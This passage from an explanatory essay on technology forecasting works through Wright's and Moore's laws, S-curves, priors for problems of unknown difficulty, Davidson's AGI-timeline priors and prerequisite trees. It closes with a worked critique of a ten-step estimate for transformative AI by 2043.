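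*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond 2025) reviews a decade of work on such models at Oxford's Institute for New Economic Thinking. As part of that work, Lafond and colleagues put error bars on Wright's law and found that if production keeps growing at its past rate, the error formula is the same as for Moore's law. If production grows twice as fast as before, the part of the variance that comes from the uncertain trend is four times as large, because the forecaster is projecting further along the curve. In hindcasts for 51 technologies, Wright's law was only slightly more accurate than Moore's law, and their forecasts usually erred in the same direction.

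*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) applied this version of Wright's law to past data on solar power, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. For solar power, wind and batteries, most later costs were within the 95% range. The forecasts for electrolysers were less accurate, but their ranges were already very wide because the record was short and erratic.

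The models behind much climate policy did far worse on solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average projected fall was 2.6% a year and none reached 6%, but costs fell by 15% a year, to about 20% of their starting level. The worked example above, whose numbers resemble those for solar panels, gives a central forecast of 37% of the starting cost after ten years. Simple trend extension would also have been too pessimistic, but only by about one standard deviation.

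Way and colleagues attribute part of the failure to "floor costs", levels below which modellers assumed costs could never fall. Solar costs repeatedly fell below these floors. The modellers did not intend their projections as forecasts, but energy planners relied on them because they needed some basis for their plans. The problem has continued. pv magazine's *US studies show 2050 cost forecasts for solar, wind and batteries* reports that about half of the projections for 2050 were no lower than prices buyers were already paying.

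Despite these successes, making more of a technology does not always make it cheaper. According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly flat after inflation. Carbon capture, for example, has not become cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Cost records show that some designs improve faster than others, but explaining why takes a model of their parts.

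### S-curves and hidden ceilings

No exponential trend can continue forever, so forecasters often fit an S-curve instead. In the most common version, the logistic curve, performance P grows at a yearly rate of

k × (1 − P/L)

where k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. While P is small compared with L, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is almost exactly exponential. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* uses this algebra to explain why early data reveal so little about the ceiling: L affects the curve only through a term that has barely begun to change.

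Suppose a technology initially improved by 10% a year and, at a tenth of its ceiling, has slowed only to 9%. If random shocks move yearly growth by 15 percentage points, as in the worked example, measuring the average growth rate to within one point, the size of the slowdown, would take 225 years of data. Even halfway to the ceiling, where growth has dropped to 5%, a forecaster would need about 36 years of data at that rate to be reasonably sure that growth had slowed.

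*Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that S-curves often fit past data very well but predict poorly unless the data cover both sides of the steepest point. By then, the forecaster already has much of the information they wanted. The single S-curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to AI time horizons failed in this way.

A better approach is to look for what would cause the ceiling. In coal-fired electricity, fuel makes up about 40% of the cost, and Farmer and Lafond found no long-term trend in the price of coal over 150 years. Even if everything else became free, the cost could fall only to about 40% of its present level, or to about 20% if plants also became twice as efficient. This limit is much more credible than the floors for solar power because it follows from an input whose price has a long record.

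A technology can also pass one ceiling after another. Suppose a new approach appears every ten years, and each has a ceiling ten times as high as the last. Each approach follows its own S-curve, but their sum grows tenfold every decade, which is a straight line with a slight ripple on a logarithmic chart. If the ceilings were all equally high, the sum would be a straight line on an ordinary chart. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (2025) models AI development as a sum of S-curves.

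Computer chips show how one curve can flatten while the trend continues. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) notes that growth in chips' clock frequency and in the speed of a single sequence of instructions has stopped or slowed sharply. Transistor counts kept rising because manufacturers put more processor cores on each chip, which helps only software that can divide its work between cores. A forecaster who extended the clock frequency curve would have concluded that progress was ending, but using transistor counts instead would have hidden the change in how chips were improving.

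A straight trend line built from successive S-curves continues only while new approaches keep arriving on time. If the next approach doesn't arrive, the trend will flatten. The data up to that point will look the same whether or not a new approach is about to appear.

### What a trend assumes about effort

Anyone who extends a Moore's law trend assumes that research effort will keep growing as before. For chip density, that means research effort grows about 6.8% a year and r doesn't change.

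Wright's law makes part of this assumption explicit, because the forecaster has to choose a path for production. Lafond and colleagues estimate that the logarithm of solar panel prices fell by 0.12 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production grew by 0.32. If that growth slowed to 0.10, prices would fall by only 0.04 a year under Wright's law. After ten years, panels would cost 68% of today's price, compared with 30% under Moore's law. The two laws are hard to tell apart in past data, but their forecasts can differ by more than a factor of two once a market fills up. It is not settled which would be right, since Way and colleagues also cite some evidence that progress does not slow when a technology reaches saturation.

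A failure of this assumption takes a long time to detect from cost data. In the worked example, if progress stopped tomorrow and cost stayed at its current level, the forecast would be off by only about 1.4 standard deviations after five years. The gap would take 13 years to reach two standard deviations, and longer with the wider error bars that allow for persistent shocks.

Data on the inputs can give an earlier warning. The clearest sign is slower growth in research spending, staff or production, even if all three are still rising, because the trend depends on their growth, not their level. Another sign is effort growing much faster than the economy, since its share of money and workers cannot keep rising indefinitely. In the cost data, a forecaster can look for several misses in a row in the same direction, or for an input that isn't getting cheaper and makes up a growing share of the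 total cost, as fuel does in coal-fired electricity.

The assumption can also fail in the other direction. If companies suddenly expand their research, a trend fitted to quieter years will underestimate progress, and the error bars will be too narrow because no past shock was that large.

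## Setting odds on a problem of unknown difficulty

Trend forecasts need a record of gradual progress, and some problems don't have one. A conjecture is either settled or open, and it may be hard to tell from decades of failed attempts how close anyone came. Forecasters can still set odds on such a problem, based on how much effort has already failed to solve it.

### Spreading belief over orders of magnitude

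In the essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Cotton-Barratt assumes that each problem takes a certain total effort to solve, and that anything less achieves nothing. "Difficulty" here means that total, not the parameter β. The essay's examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling Goldbach's conjecture about prime numbers. People don't know the difficulty of such problems even to within a factor of ten. As a rough test, no tenfold range should seem more than about 30% likely to contain the true difficulty.

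Someone who knows this little has little reason to think that a difficulty between 1,000 and 10,000 researcher-years is more likely than one between 10,000 and 100,000. Cotton-Barratt therefore spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude, which statisticians call a log-uniform prior. (A prior is a set of probabilities chosen before seeing the evidence.) If every number of researcher-years up to 100 million were treated as equally likely instead, 90% of the belief would fall above 10 million. The justification for the log-uniform prior is only approximate, because a forecaster's real beliefs would form a smooth, wide curve, and a flat line is a reasonable approximation only of its middle.

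If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is:

log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose a problem's difficulty lies between 100 and 100 million researcher-years, and is equally likely to fall in any of the six tenfold steps in that range. If researchers have already spent 10,000 researcher-years without success, the first two steps are ruled out and the other four each have a 25% chance. Increasing the total effort tenfold, to 100,000 researcher-years, therefore has a 25% chance of solving the problem. A doubling covers about 0.30 of a tenfold step, so doubling the total effort has a 0.30 × 25%, or about 7.5%, chance of solving it.

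Before work began, every doubling of resources within the range had the same 5% chance of solving the problem. Expected benefit therefore grows with the logarithm of resources, and going from 1,000 to 2,000 researcher-years is worth as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. Each additional researcher-year is worth less than the one before. If 10,000 researcher-years have not solved the problem, the next one has about a 1 in 92,000 chance of doing so.

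The average difficulty is a poor guide to the odds because the highest possible values pull it up. In this example, the average is now about 11 million researcher-years, but there is an even chance of success by 1 million.

### Pareto priors and Lindy's law

The upper bound is often a guess, but a flat spread needs one, because infinitely many equal steps can't add up to 100%. The alternative is to require that the odds depend only on the ratio of future effort to past effort. Let S(z) be the probability that the problem is still unsolved after effort z. The requirement is that S(2z) ÷ S(z) is the same for every z, and likewise for any other multiple. Only a power law meets it:

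S(z) = (x/z)^α

This is the Pareto distribution. With exponent α, each doubling of effort has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance of success. An α of 0.11 gives about 7%, close to the example above, and an α of 1 gives 50%.

Under the log-uniform prior, each failed tenfold step rules out part of the range, so the chance of success in the next one rises from 25% to 33%, then 50%, then 100%. Under a Pareto prior, the chance stays the same after each failure.

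In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) used a Pareto distribution to forecast when researchers would have a clear idea of how much more progress was needed to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. They did not forecast when AGI itself would arrive. They concluded that a Pareto distribution justifies more emphasis on short-term strategies than a bell curve with the same median, because it puts more probability on early dates.

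If effort is the same every year, a forecaster can measure it in time. With an α of 1, after T years of waiting, the chance of waiting more than t years longer is:

T ÷ (T + t)

This is one form of Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on. The same formula follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall at any point in the wait. If the T years so far are a fraction f of the wait, its full length is T/f, which is longer than T + t whenever f is below T/(T + t). The wait then has an even chance of ending within another T years and a 25% chance of ending within T/3.

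People also use "Lindy's law" for the claim that expected remaining life is proportional to current age. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signs of alien technology might last, proves that this claim also implies a power law, but a steeper one. If the average remaining wait equals the time already waited, α is 2 and the chance of a longer wait is the square of the formula above. With an α of 1, the average remaining wait is infinite, and T is only the median.

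### When the next transformer might come

Scott Alexander's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) applies Lindy's law to AI. Alexander wrote it for people who think that AGI needs a new paradigm and must therefore be far away. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, nine years before the post. By Lindy's law, the chance of waiting more than three further years for an equally large advance is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of one within three years is 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the same calculation gives a 25% chance within about five years.

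These figures depend on the median form of the law. With an α of 2, the chance of a successor to the transformer would reach 25% after 1.4 years instead of three, and 50% after 3.7 years instead of nine.

The formula also gives odd results just after a breakthrough. In 2018, a year after the transformer, it would have given even odds of another advance as large within a year. It can also overestimate the chance of an early advance after a longer wait. Alexander's list of landmarks has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1976, the formula would have given even odds of the next landmark by 1985. It would also have given a 21% chance of a wait lasting until 2010 or later, so this miss doesn't refute it, and hardly any result could with so few landmarks.

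Alexander expects the next paradigm to come sooner than the law predicts because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast, which is a reason to measure the wait in effort instead of years. Suppose yearly research effort had doubled every three years since 2017 and kept doing so. The next three years would then contain slightly more effort than the previous nine, and the same formula would give a 53% chance within three years. That result depends on setting α to 1, which gives every doubling of cumulative effort an even chance of success. At 7.5% per doubling, as in the earlier example, the chance within three years would be only about 8%. Alexander's 25% is one reasonable figure within this very wide range. These odds don't cover whether a new paradigm would speed up progress or just continue the old trend.

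### Semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) tried to base such odds on more than how long a problem has gone unsolved. The report treats AI research as a series of trials, each of which could have produced AGI.

The starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(n + 2) after n failures and no successes. If each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, counts as a trial, there were 64 failures by the end of 2020, and the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But applied when the field began, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. With monthly trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%.

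Davidson's main correction is to choose the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the very first trial, from experience with other projects. If that probability is 1/N, the chance on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n) in the version Davidson prefers. Multiplying the chances of failure over the next m trials gives the chance of still having no AGI:

(N + n − 1) ÷ (N + n − 1 + m)

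This is Lindy's law with N − 1 imaginary failures added to the real ones. Davidson's central value for N was 300. With 64 real failures and 16 years to go, the chance of no AGI by 2036 was 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then was about 4%.

Davidson acknowledged that the value of 300 came from weak comparisons. Eleven ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build took a median of 75 years, but that list contains only successes. A cautious adjustment for the missing failures gave 1/300, and an optimistic reading gave 1/50. The rarity of inventions that transform work and society suggested a value below 1/130. Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

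The answer also changed with the definition of a trial. This table shows the chances of AGI by 2036 that Davidson published in 2021:

| One trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| A 1% rise in the computing power of the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

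Treating each percentage rise as a trial makes sense if the problem's difficulty is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, as in Cotton-Barratt's model. The researcher figure is higher than the calendar figure because Davidson assumed that AI research was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for US research as a whole, so each year contained more trials. Computing power was growing faster still. Davidson gave each definition a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI is impossible a weight of 10%, and arrived at an overall probability of 8%.

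These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. They show what someone could reasonably have believed knowing only how much effort had gone into AI and that it had not produced AGI by 2020. By design, the method excludes how capable AI systems are, so evidence such as the rise in METR's time horizons doesn't affect its estimates. A forecaster today would have to adjust the prior heavily for such evidence. The method is more useful for problems where partial progress can't yet be observed.

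### Testing the assumptions

In the researcher-year example, the lower bound of 100 no longer affects the forecast, because past effort has already exceeded it, but the upper bound has a large effect. Lowering it from 100 million to 1 million researcher-years raises the chance for the next tenfold step from 25% to 50%, and raising it to 10 billion cuts the chance to 17%. If a decision depends on where the chance falls within that range, the forecaster needs a better reason for the upper bound than ignorance.

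The odds also depend on which past effort counts. Suppose only 1,000 of the 10,000 researcher-years went into approaches that could have worked. Another 90,000 researcher-years would then have a 39% chance of success instead of 25%, because they would multiply the relevant effort by 91 instead of ten.

The start date raises the same issue for odds based on time. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, Davidson's calendar method gives 12% for AGI by 2036 if the count starts in 2000, 9% if it starts in 1956 and 0.2% if it starts in 5000 BC. The last figure is so low because the method counts a year in the ancient world the same as a year of modern research. When Davidson weighted years by population, economic growth or technological progress, it rose to between 4% and 5%. With a first-trial probability of 1/1000, starting in 2000 or 1956 makes almost no difference, because a forecaster who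 expects a very long wait learns little from a few decades of failure.

Some knowledge about costs makes the flat prior plainly wrong. In a comment on the forum post *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, Cotton-Barratt gives the example of ending the COVID-19 pandemic with a vaccine. Nobody had spent anything on the problem at the outset, but raising spending from $1 million to $2 million clearly had no appreciable chance of solving it, because neither sum could pay for distributing doses to billions of people. Raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion did have an appreciable chance. When part of the cost is known, a forecaster should set that part aside and apply the prior only to the uncertain part.

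A problem can also have a known but slow solution. If a brute-force method would certainly solve it after 1 million researcher-years of work, the half of the remaining probability that lay between 1 million and 100 million researcher-years moves to exactly 1 million. The odds of finding a shortcut with less work than that stay the same.

Other problems may have no solution. Suppose the forecaster had started with a 20% chance that the problem was impossible. After 10,000 researcher-years of failure, that chance rises to 27%, and the chance of success in the next tenfold step is 18%, rather than the 25% it would be without this allowance. After 10 million researcher-years, the chance that the problem is impossible reaches 60%, whereas the prior without the allowance would make success in the next step certain. Even a small initial doubt therefore matters more as failures accumulate.

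Both priors give some chance of success tomorrow, even when researchers can see that they are far from a solution. Cotton-Barratt notes that nobody thinks another $100 spent today will deliver fusion power. Davidson tested models in which AGI requires several steps in sequence. These models gave much lower odds at first, but after a few decades their odds were within a factor of two of the simpler method's, because by then only one step might remain.

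### How long conjectures stay open

Mathematics allows a partial check because the dates when conjectures were posed and settled are often known. In 2010, Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland used the time it took to solve 18 other problems to estimate a roughly 50% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. P versus NP is the question of whether every puzzle whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Critics objected that a sample of solved problems leaves out those that have stayed open longest.

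*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) examines 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 of them settled and 84 open. A model with a constant 1% chance of a solution each year fitted the data about as well as more complicated models. Hisano and Sornette warned that the data were not enough to identify the true pattern, partly because the number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, which leaves few old ones to observe.

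They estimated a 41% chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. A yearly chance of 1% gives that figure over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But this includes the chance of a solution before 2012, when the problem was still open. Over the 12 years that remained, the same rate gives about 11%.

In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page from the research group AI Impacts, Bergal estimated that conjectures have a half-life of 117 years, or about a 0.6% chance of being solved each year. The estimate also takes into account the years in which unsolved conjectures stayed open.

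A constant yearly chance of a solution contradicts Lindy's law measured in years. For a conjecture open for ten years, Lindy's law gives even odds of a solution within another ten, while Bergal's half-life gives a 6% chance. Part of the gap may come from selection, since questions answered quickly rarely become famous conjectures.

Growing effort may explain the rest. If total effort grows at a steady percentage rate, a fixed chance of a solution per doubling of effort becomes a fixed chance per year. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* uses this reasoning to argue that returns to mathematical effort are roughly logarithmic. If effort grows by 2% a year, Bergal's half-life implies an α of about 0.3, or a 19% chance of a solution per doubling. This estimate assumes that work on old conjectures has grown as fast as mathematics as a whole, but nobody has measured whether it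 has.

Odds per year become unreliable when effort jumps, as it has in mathematics since capable AI arrived. In *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, Jin, Ke and Sui (2026) examined 32,944 mathematics papers posted between March and August 2026. The share reporting substantive use of AI rose from 1.4% to 14%, and such papers reported full resolutions of 510 named open problems, at least 50 of which dated from before 1990. The total is somewhat too high because it includes a few results that mathematicians had proved long ago, such as Grothendieck's vanishing theorem. Forecasters also can't calculate a success rate from it, because nobody knows how many problems people tried and failed to solve with AI.

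A benchmark avoids that gap by fixing the list of problems in advance. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, tested five AI models on 68 open conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. (This Bloom is the mathematician Thomas Bloom, not the economist.) Each attempt was limited to $300 and 72 hours. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, settled two of the conjectures (3%), and the other four models settled none. At Bergal's rate, mathematicians would settle about 0.4 of the 68 in a year. Two successes are too few for a precise comparison, but they make the historical yearly rate look far too low as a forecast.

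A problem's age may be a poor guide to how much work has gone into it. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, many of the Erdős problems that AI solved were obscure and had been forgotten by mathematicians. A question from the 1970s may have had only a few weeks of attention, in which case one serious attempt could multiply the total effort many times over. Most of the 68 problems in the benchmark had received a great deal of attention, so an attempt of the same size would increase the total by a much smaller proportion.

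### One problem or a whole field

For a single problem, logarithmic returns describe a forecaster's uncertainty about its difficulty. An effort given a 25% chance of success will still either succeed or fail. In a field with many separate problems, the same curve can describe actual progress. If a field has 600 problems, with 100 in each of six tenfold ranges of difficulty, and researchers solve the easiest first, each tenfold increase in total effort solves about 100 more.

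In *The law of logarithmic returns*, Cotton-Barratt argues that many fields behave roughly like this. If so, a field whose resources grow exponentially should produce results at a steady rate. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher reported this pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries. Approvals of new drugs in the United States have also stayed roughly steady while spending grew exponentially, although drug research may have slowed for reasons other than a shortage of easy discoveries.

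A forecaster can use this to make a simple estimate of the value of extra research. In Cotton-Barratt's illustration, medical research grows by 3% a year and adds six months of healthy life expectancy per decade. Each 3% increase in resources therefore adds about 0.6 months, and doubling them would add about 14 months.

A technology can improve at a steady exponential rate even if the number of discoveries grows only logarithmically with effort. If each of the 600 solutions improves the technology by 1%, every tenfold increase in effort makes it about 2.7 times as good. This is a single-line model with an r of about 0.43. Wright's law can arise in the same way if production experience leads to discoveries that each cut costs by a certain percentage.

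The pattern seems to differ in new fields. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors scales with the logarithm of the total number of contributors in mature fields, but with its square root in new ones. Under a square-root rule, quadrupling the number of contributors doubles the number of first-rate ones, however large the field already is. Counting contributors is a crude way to measure progress, but the result suggests that a forecaster who assumes logarithmic returns in a new field may underestimate what more researchers would achieve.

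## Laying out the stages and prerequisites of an advance

In Cotton-Barratt's model, a problem is a single block of work of unknown size. Forecasters often know more than that. Many advances require certain others first, and some of those already exist. Laying out the prerequisites in a chain or a tree helps to show which are still missing.

### From basic research to product

The simplest layout is the stage model, a chain in which basic research produces knowledge, applied research uses it to address a practical problem, development turns the result into a working design, and companies then make and sell the product.

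People usually trace this model to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed US military research during the Second World War. His 1945 report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, argued for public funding of basic research and called it the pacemaker of technological progress. But the historian Benoît Godin pointed out in 2006 that the report never sets out a sequence of stages. He found that scientists, business-school researchers and economists added the stages gradually over several decades, and that official statistics helped to establish them by dividing research spending into the same categories.

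Engineers were improving the steam engine for a century before physicists worked out thermodynamics. This is a well-known counterexample to the chain, which implies that no product can arrive before the science behind it. The chain also implies that a cut in basic research today would lead to fewer new products years later.

Stephen Kline and Nathan Rosenberg proposed an alternative in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986). Their "chain-linked" model starts with a possible market and a first design, then moves through detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and sales. Problems at any stage can send the work back to an earlier one. Research runs alongside the chain, and engineers turn to it only when existing knowledge is not enough, which can happen as late as production.

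Feedback makes projects longer and their dates less certain. Suppose a project has three stages of a year each, and each time it finishes the third, there is a 50% chance that it must start again. The average duration is six years instead of three, and one project in four takes nine years or more.

### Tracing innovations back to research

In the 1960s, two American studies tried to measure how much basic research had contributed to innovations. For Project Hindsight, the Department of Defense examined 20 weapon systems and identified 710 research and development "events" that had contributed to them. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, were science with no practical goal.

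The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, sponsored a 1968 study called TRACES. It followed five innovations back to their origins: magnetic ferrites, the video recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and matrix isolation, a way of trapping reactive molecules in frozen gas. Of about 340 events in those histories, 70% were research with no practical mission, 20% were research with a practical mission, and 10% were development.

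Much of the disagreement comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight mostly covered the previous 20 years and counted what made a new weapon better than its predecessor. TRACES went back about 50 years and found that research without a practical mission was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, so Hindsight's window would have missed much of it. The studies also chose different kinds of innovation, and each result suited its sponsor. Both gave minor and major events equal weight. Because both started from successes, neither could show how often basic research leads to no innovation.

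TRACES also found that about 90% of the research without a practical mission was complete ten years before the innovation. The study covered only five innovations, so it is weak evidence for a general rule. If the pattern is typical, though, forecasters can mostly take basic science as given and concentrate on applied work when they look ten years ahead, but not when they look 30 years ahead.

### Drawing a technology tree

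A chain can't represent an advance that needs two things at once, or one that could use either of two. A technology tree can represent both, and is easiest to draw by working backwards from the target. In *SciPaths*, Chamoun, Chi and colleagues (2026) asked expert annotators what they would still need if they had to realise the target tomorrow. An item counted as a prerequisite only if the target could not exist in its claimed form without it. A forecaster can then ask the same question about each missing prerequisite, until every branch ends in something that exists or something nobody knows how to do.

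The next step is to mark which prerequisites are necessary and which are alternatives to each other. Weather forecasting, for example, needed a way to send messages faster than the weather moves. The telegraph provided this first, but radio would also have worked. A tree that lists "fast communication" as necessary, with the telegraph and radio as alternatives beneath it, is therefore more accurate than one that lists the telegraph as necessary.

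These markings affect the expected date. Suppose two technologies will each arrive in either 2030 or 2040, with even and independent odds. An advance that needs both has a 25% chance of being possible in 2030, compared with 75% for an advance that can use either.

Étienne Fortier-Dubois did not make this distinction when he built the historical tree described in Asterisk. He added a link wherever a source described an invention as an improvement, evolution, application or consequence of an earlier one, so the revolver leads to the movie camera even though making a film doesn't require a revolver. The tree has only about 1,700 links for its 1,550 technologies, roughly one each, so it must omit most prerequisites.

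Fortier-Dubois acknowledges other faults in the tree. Most of its information comes from Wikipedia, and even the compass and semiconductors were missing for months. Each technology has a single date, which can be arbitrary. The light-emitting diode could date from 1927, when a Soviet scientist made one that worked, from 1962, when American companies reinvented it, or from 1968, when the first practical displays appeared. When several people invented the same thing independently, the tree usually shows only the first. It also leaves out failed approaches, which a forecaster would need in order to estimate how often a branch succeeds.

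### Extracting prerequisites from papers

Drawing trees by hand is slow, and language models can now do some of the work. For *The Scientific Contribution Graph*, Jansen (2026) used one to extract the contributions from 655,000 open-access papers and match them to the earlier contributions they built on. The graph has 6 million contributions and 36 million links, and cost about $80,000 to compute.

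The extraction seems fairly accurate. Jansen checked 149 of the prerequisites by hand and judged 7% to be wrong. Two other language models reviewed a sample of 250 links, and one rated 4% as errors and the other 12%. But a link shows only what researchers built on, so the graph gives little information about what else might have worked.

Jansen also tested whether language models could recognise the prerequisites of a new contribution. Each model received descriptions of the contribution and of 100 earlier ones, and had to rank the true prerequisites above similar but irrelevant work. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about 0.12. On papers published after each model's training data ended, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, scored 0.14, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.48. Opus did only slightly better on older papers, at 0.53, so memory of the literature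 probably doesn't explain most of its success.

The test in *SciPaths* is harder because the model has to name the prerequisites without a list to choose from. Experts listed the prerequisites of 262 contributions from machine learning and language processing, spending 45 to 60 minutes on each. The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found about 25% of the prerequisites on the experts' lists, and only 16% of its suggestions matched. A more lenient judge gave higher scores, but every model still missed most of the prerequisites. In a pilot, pairs of experts agreed on about 74% of prerequisites.

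The models were best at naming concrete resources. Gemini found 46% of the AI models that a contribution started from, but only 12% of the core methods. In an example from Chamoun and colleagues, a model might name a broad technique, such as asynchronous reinforcement learning, but miss the specific mechanism for handling out-of-date training data.

This is a serious weakness for forecasting, because a missing method often holds an advance back. A forecaster's task is also closer to this test than to Jansen's, since nobody gives forecasters a list of 100 candidates that includes the right answers. Both tests are easier than real forecasting in one respect, because they describe the target as its inventors did after it worked.

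### How the layout changes the odds

Suppose an advance needs ten steps and each has an 80% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.8^10, or 11%.

Now suppose there are two independent routes to every step, each with an 80% chance of working. A step then fails only if both routes fail, which has a 4% chance. Each step now has a 96% chance of success, so the chance that all ten succeed rises to 66%.

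That improvement requires that any route to one step can be combined with any route to the next. If two rival projects must each complete their own ten steps and can't use each other's results, the chance that at least one succeeds is only 20%. The estimated chance of success therefore depends heavily on whether a tree's alternatives replace single parts or whole systems.

Correlation between required steps also raises the odds that they all succeed. Suppose conditions are equally likely to be good or bad, perhaps depending on funding, and each step has a 95% chance of success in good conditions and a 65% chance in bad ones. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance that all ten succeed is now 31%, because successes tend to occur together.

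Multiplication is still valid if each probability takes the earlier successes into account. In this example, nine successes would be strong evidence that conditions are good, so the tenth step should get 94%, not 80%. Forecasters who estimate each step on its own and then multiply leave out this evidence. Correlation between alternative routes has the opposite effect, lowering the chance that at least one works. If whatever blocks the first route also blocks the second, the second does not improve the chance of success.

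### Ten steps to transformative AI

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) applied this method to AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They estimated the chance of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones succeeded. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK and Ted Sanders at OpenAI.

| Step | Chance by 2043 |
|---|---|
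| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for work equal to a person's | 16% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them at scale | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
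| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The total is very sensitive to the individual estimates. The ten probabilities have a typical value (geometric mean) of 58%. If it were 79%, the total would be 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same method and got 41% for 2100, which requires a typical value of about 91%.

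In *Technology Forecasting*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the main objection to such calculations, which is that a technology needs only one route that works. A flaw in one design therefore doesn't show that the goal is out of reach. People failed to fly like birds but succeeded with balloons, propellers and jets. The Manhattan Project pursued several ways of making material for a bomb because any one of them would be enough.

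Branwen accepts that some goals have a bottleneck. One example is iterated embryo selection, which would breed many generations of human embryos in a laboratory. It requires turning stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one effective way to do that. A rival approach, genome synthesis, builds a genome from scratch and can use any of several methods of joining DNA. Branwen expects genome synthesis to succeed first, although embryo selection has a considerable head start.

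Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this objection and acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives low odds. They argued that they had kept the steps general. The first step, for instance, allows for any algorithm that works. Their main technical assumption was that the AI would run on transistors from expensive chip factories, which seems safe for 2043. They also said that their estimates took earlier successes into account. For example, they expected companies in a world on course for such AI to build chip factories and power plants far faster than in 2023.

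This defence works better for some steps than for others. Robots are hard to do without, because the definition covers nearly all valuable work and much of that is physical. Learning faster than humans is easier to do without. An AI that started early enough could learn a job slowly, and it would have to learn it only once because it could then be copied a million times.

The five derailment steps are more doubtful. A war can't undo the first five steps if they have already happened, so these figures must refer to a world that would otherwise have reached the goal. Chip production in that world would have grown enormously and might depend less heavily on Taiwan. Sanders later accepted that their estimate of the danger from a war over Taiwan might be too high for this reason. The list also has no separate step for events that would speed up progress, such as AI taking over much of the research,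 so the other estimates have to include their effects.

Events up to December 2026 have made the first three steps look much more likely. On algorithms, METR's time horizons have risen steeply and AI systems have settled open mathematical problems. On learning, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders worried about skills that need slow or expensive feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this kind of skill with eight AI research tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 experts. This result doesn't show that AI could learn to run a company or repair a roof as quickly.

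The 16% estimate for cost now looks far too low, at least for work done on a computer. At $25 an hour, the $300 allowed for each attempt in the Erdős benchmark would buy 12 hours of human work, and two attempts succeeded. But most failed, and the estimate is for AI being this cheap at nearly every kind of work.

There is less evidence about the other steps. Success in mathematics and programming is weak evidence about robots. Chip and power production is growing quickly but faces limits. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026), the International Energy Agency projects that data centres will double their electricity use by 2030, even as slow grid connections and shortages of memory and power equipment hold back growth. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes new laws in New York and California that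 require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but these laws do not halt development.

Nothing had derailed AI progress by the end of 2026, about a sixth of the way through the period. If the risks are spread evenly over time, the chance of avoiding all five derailments through the end of 2043 has risen only from 38% to about 45%.

Raising only the first three steps to 90% each lifts the total from 0.4% to about 8%, and making all three certain would lift it only to 10%. The original figure is therefore no longer credible, but a sceptic can still get low odds from the steps on robots, chip factories and derailments. Whether those odds are reasonable depends mostly on how correlated the steps are. If AI good enough to pass the first three steps would also greatly help people design robots and chip factories, then 60% and 46% are too low for those two steps.

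### Whether prerequisites make an invention inevitable

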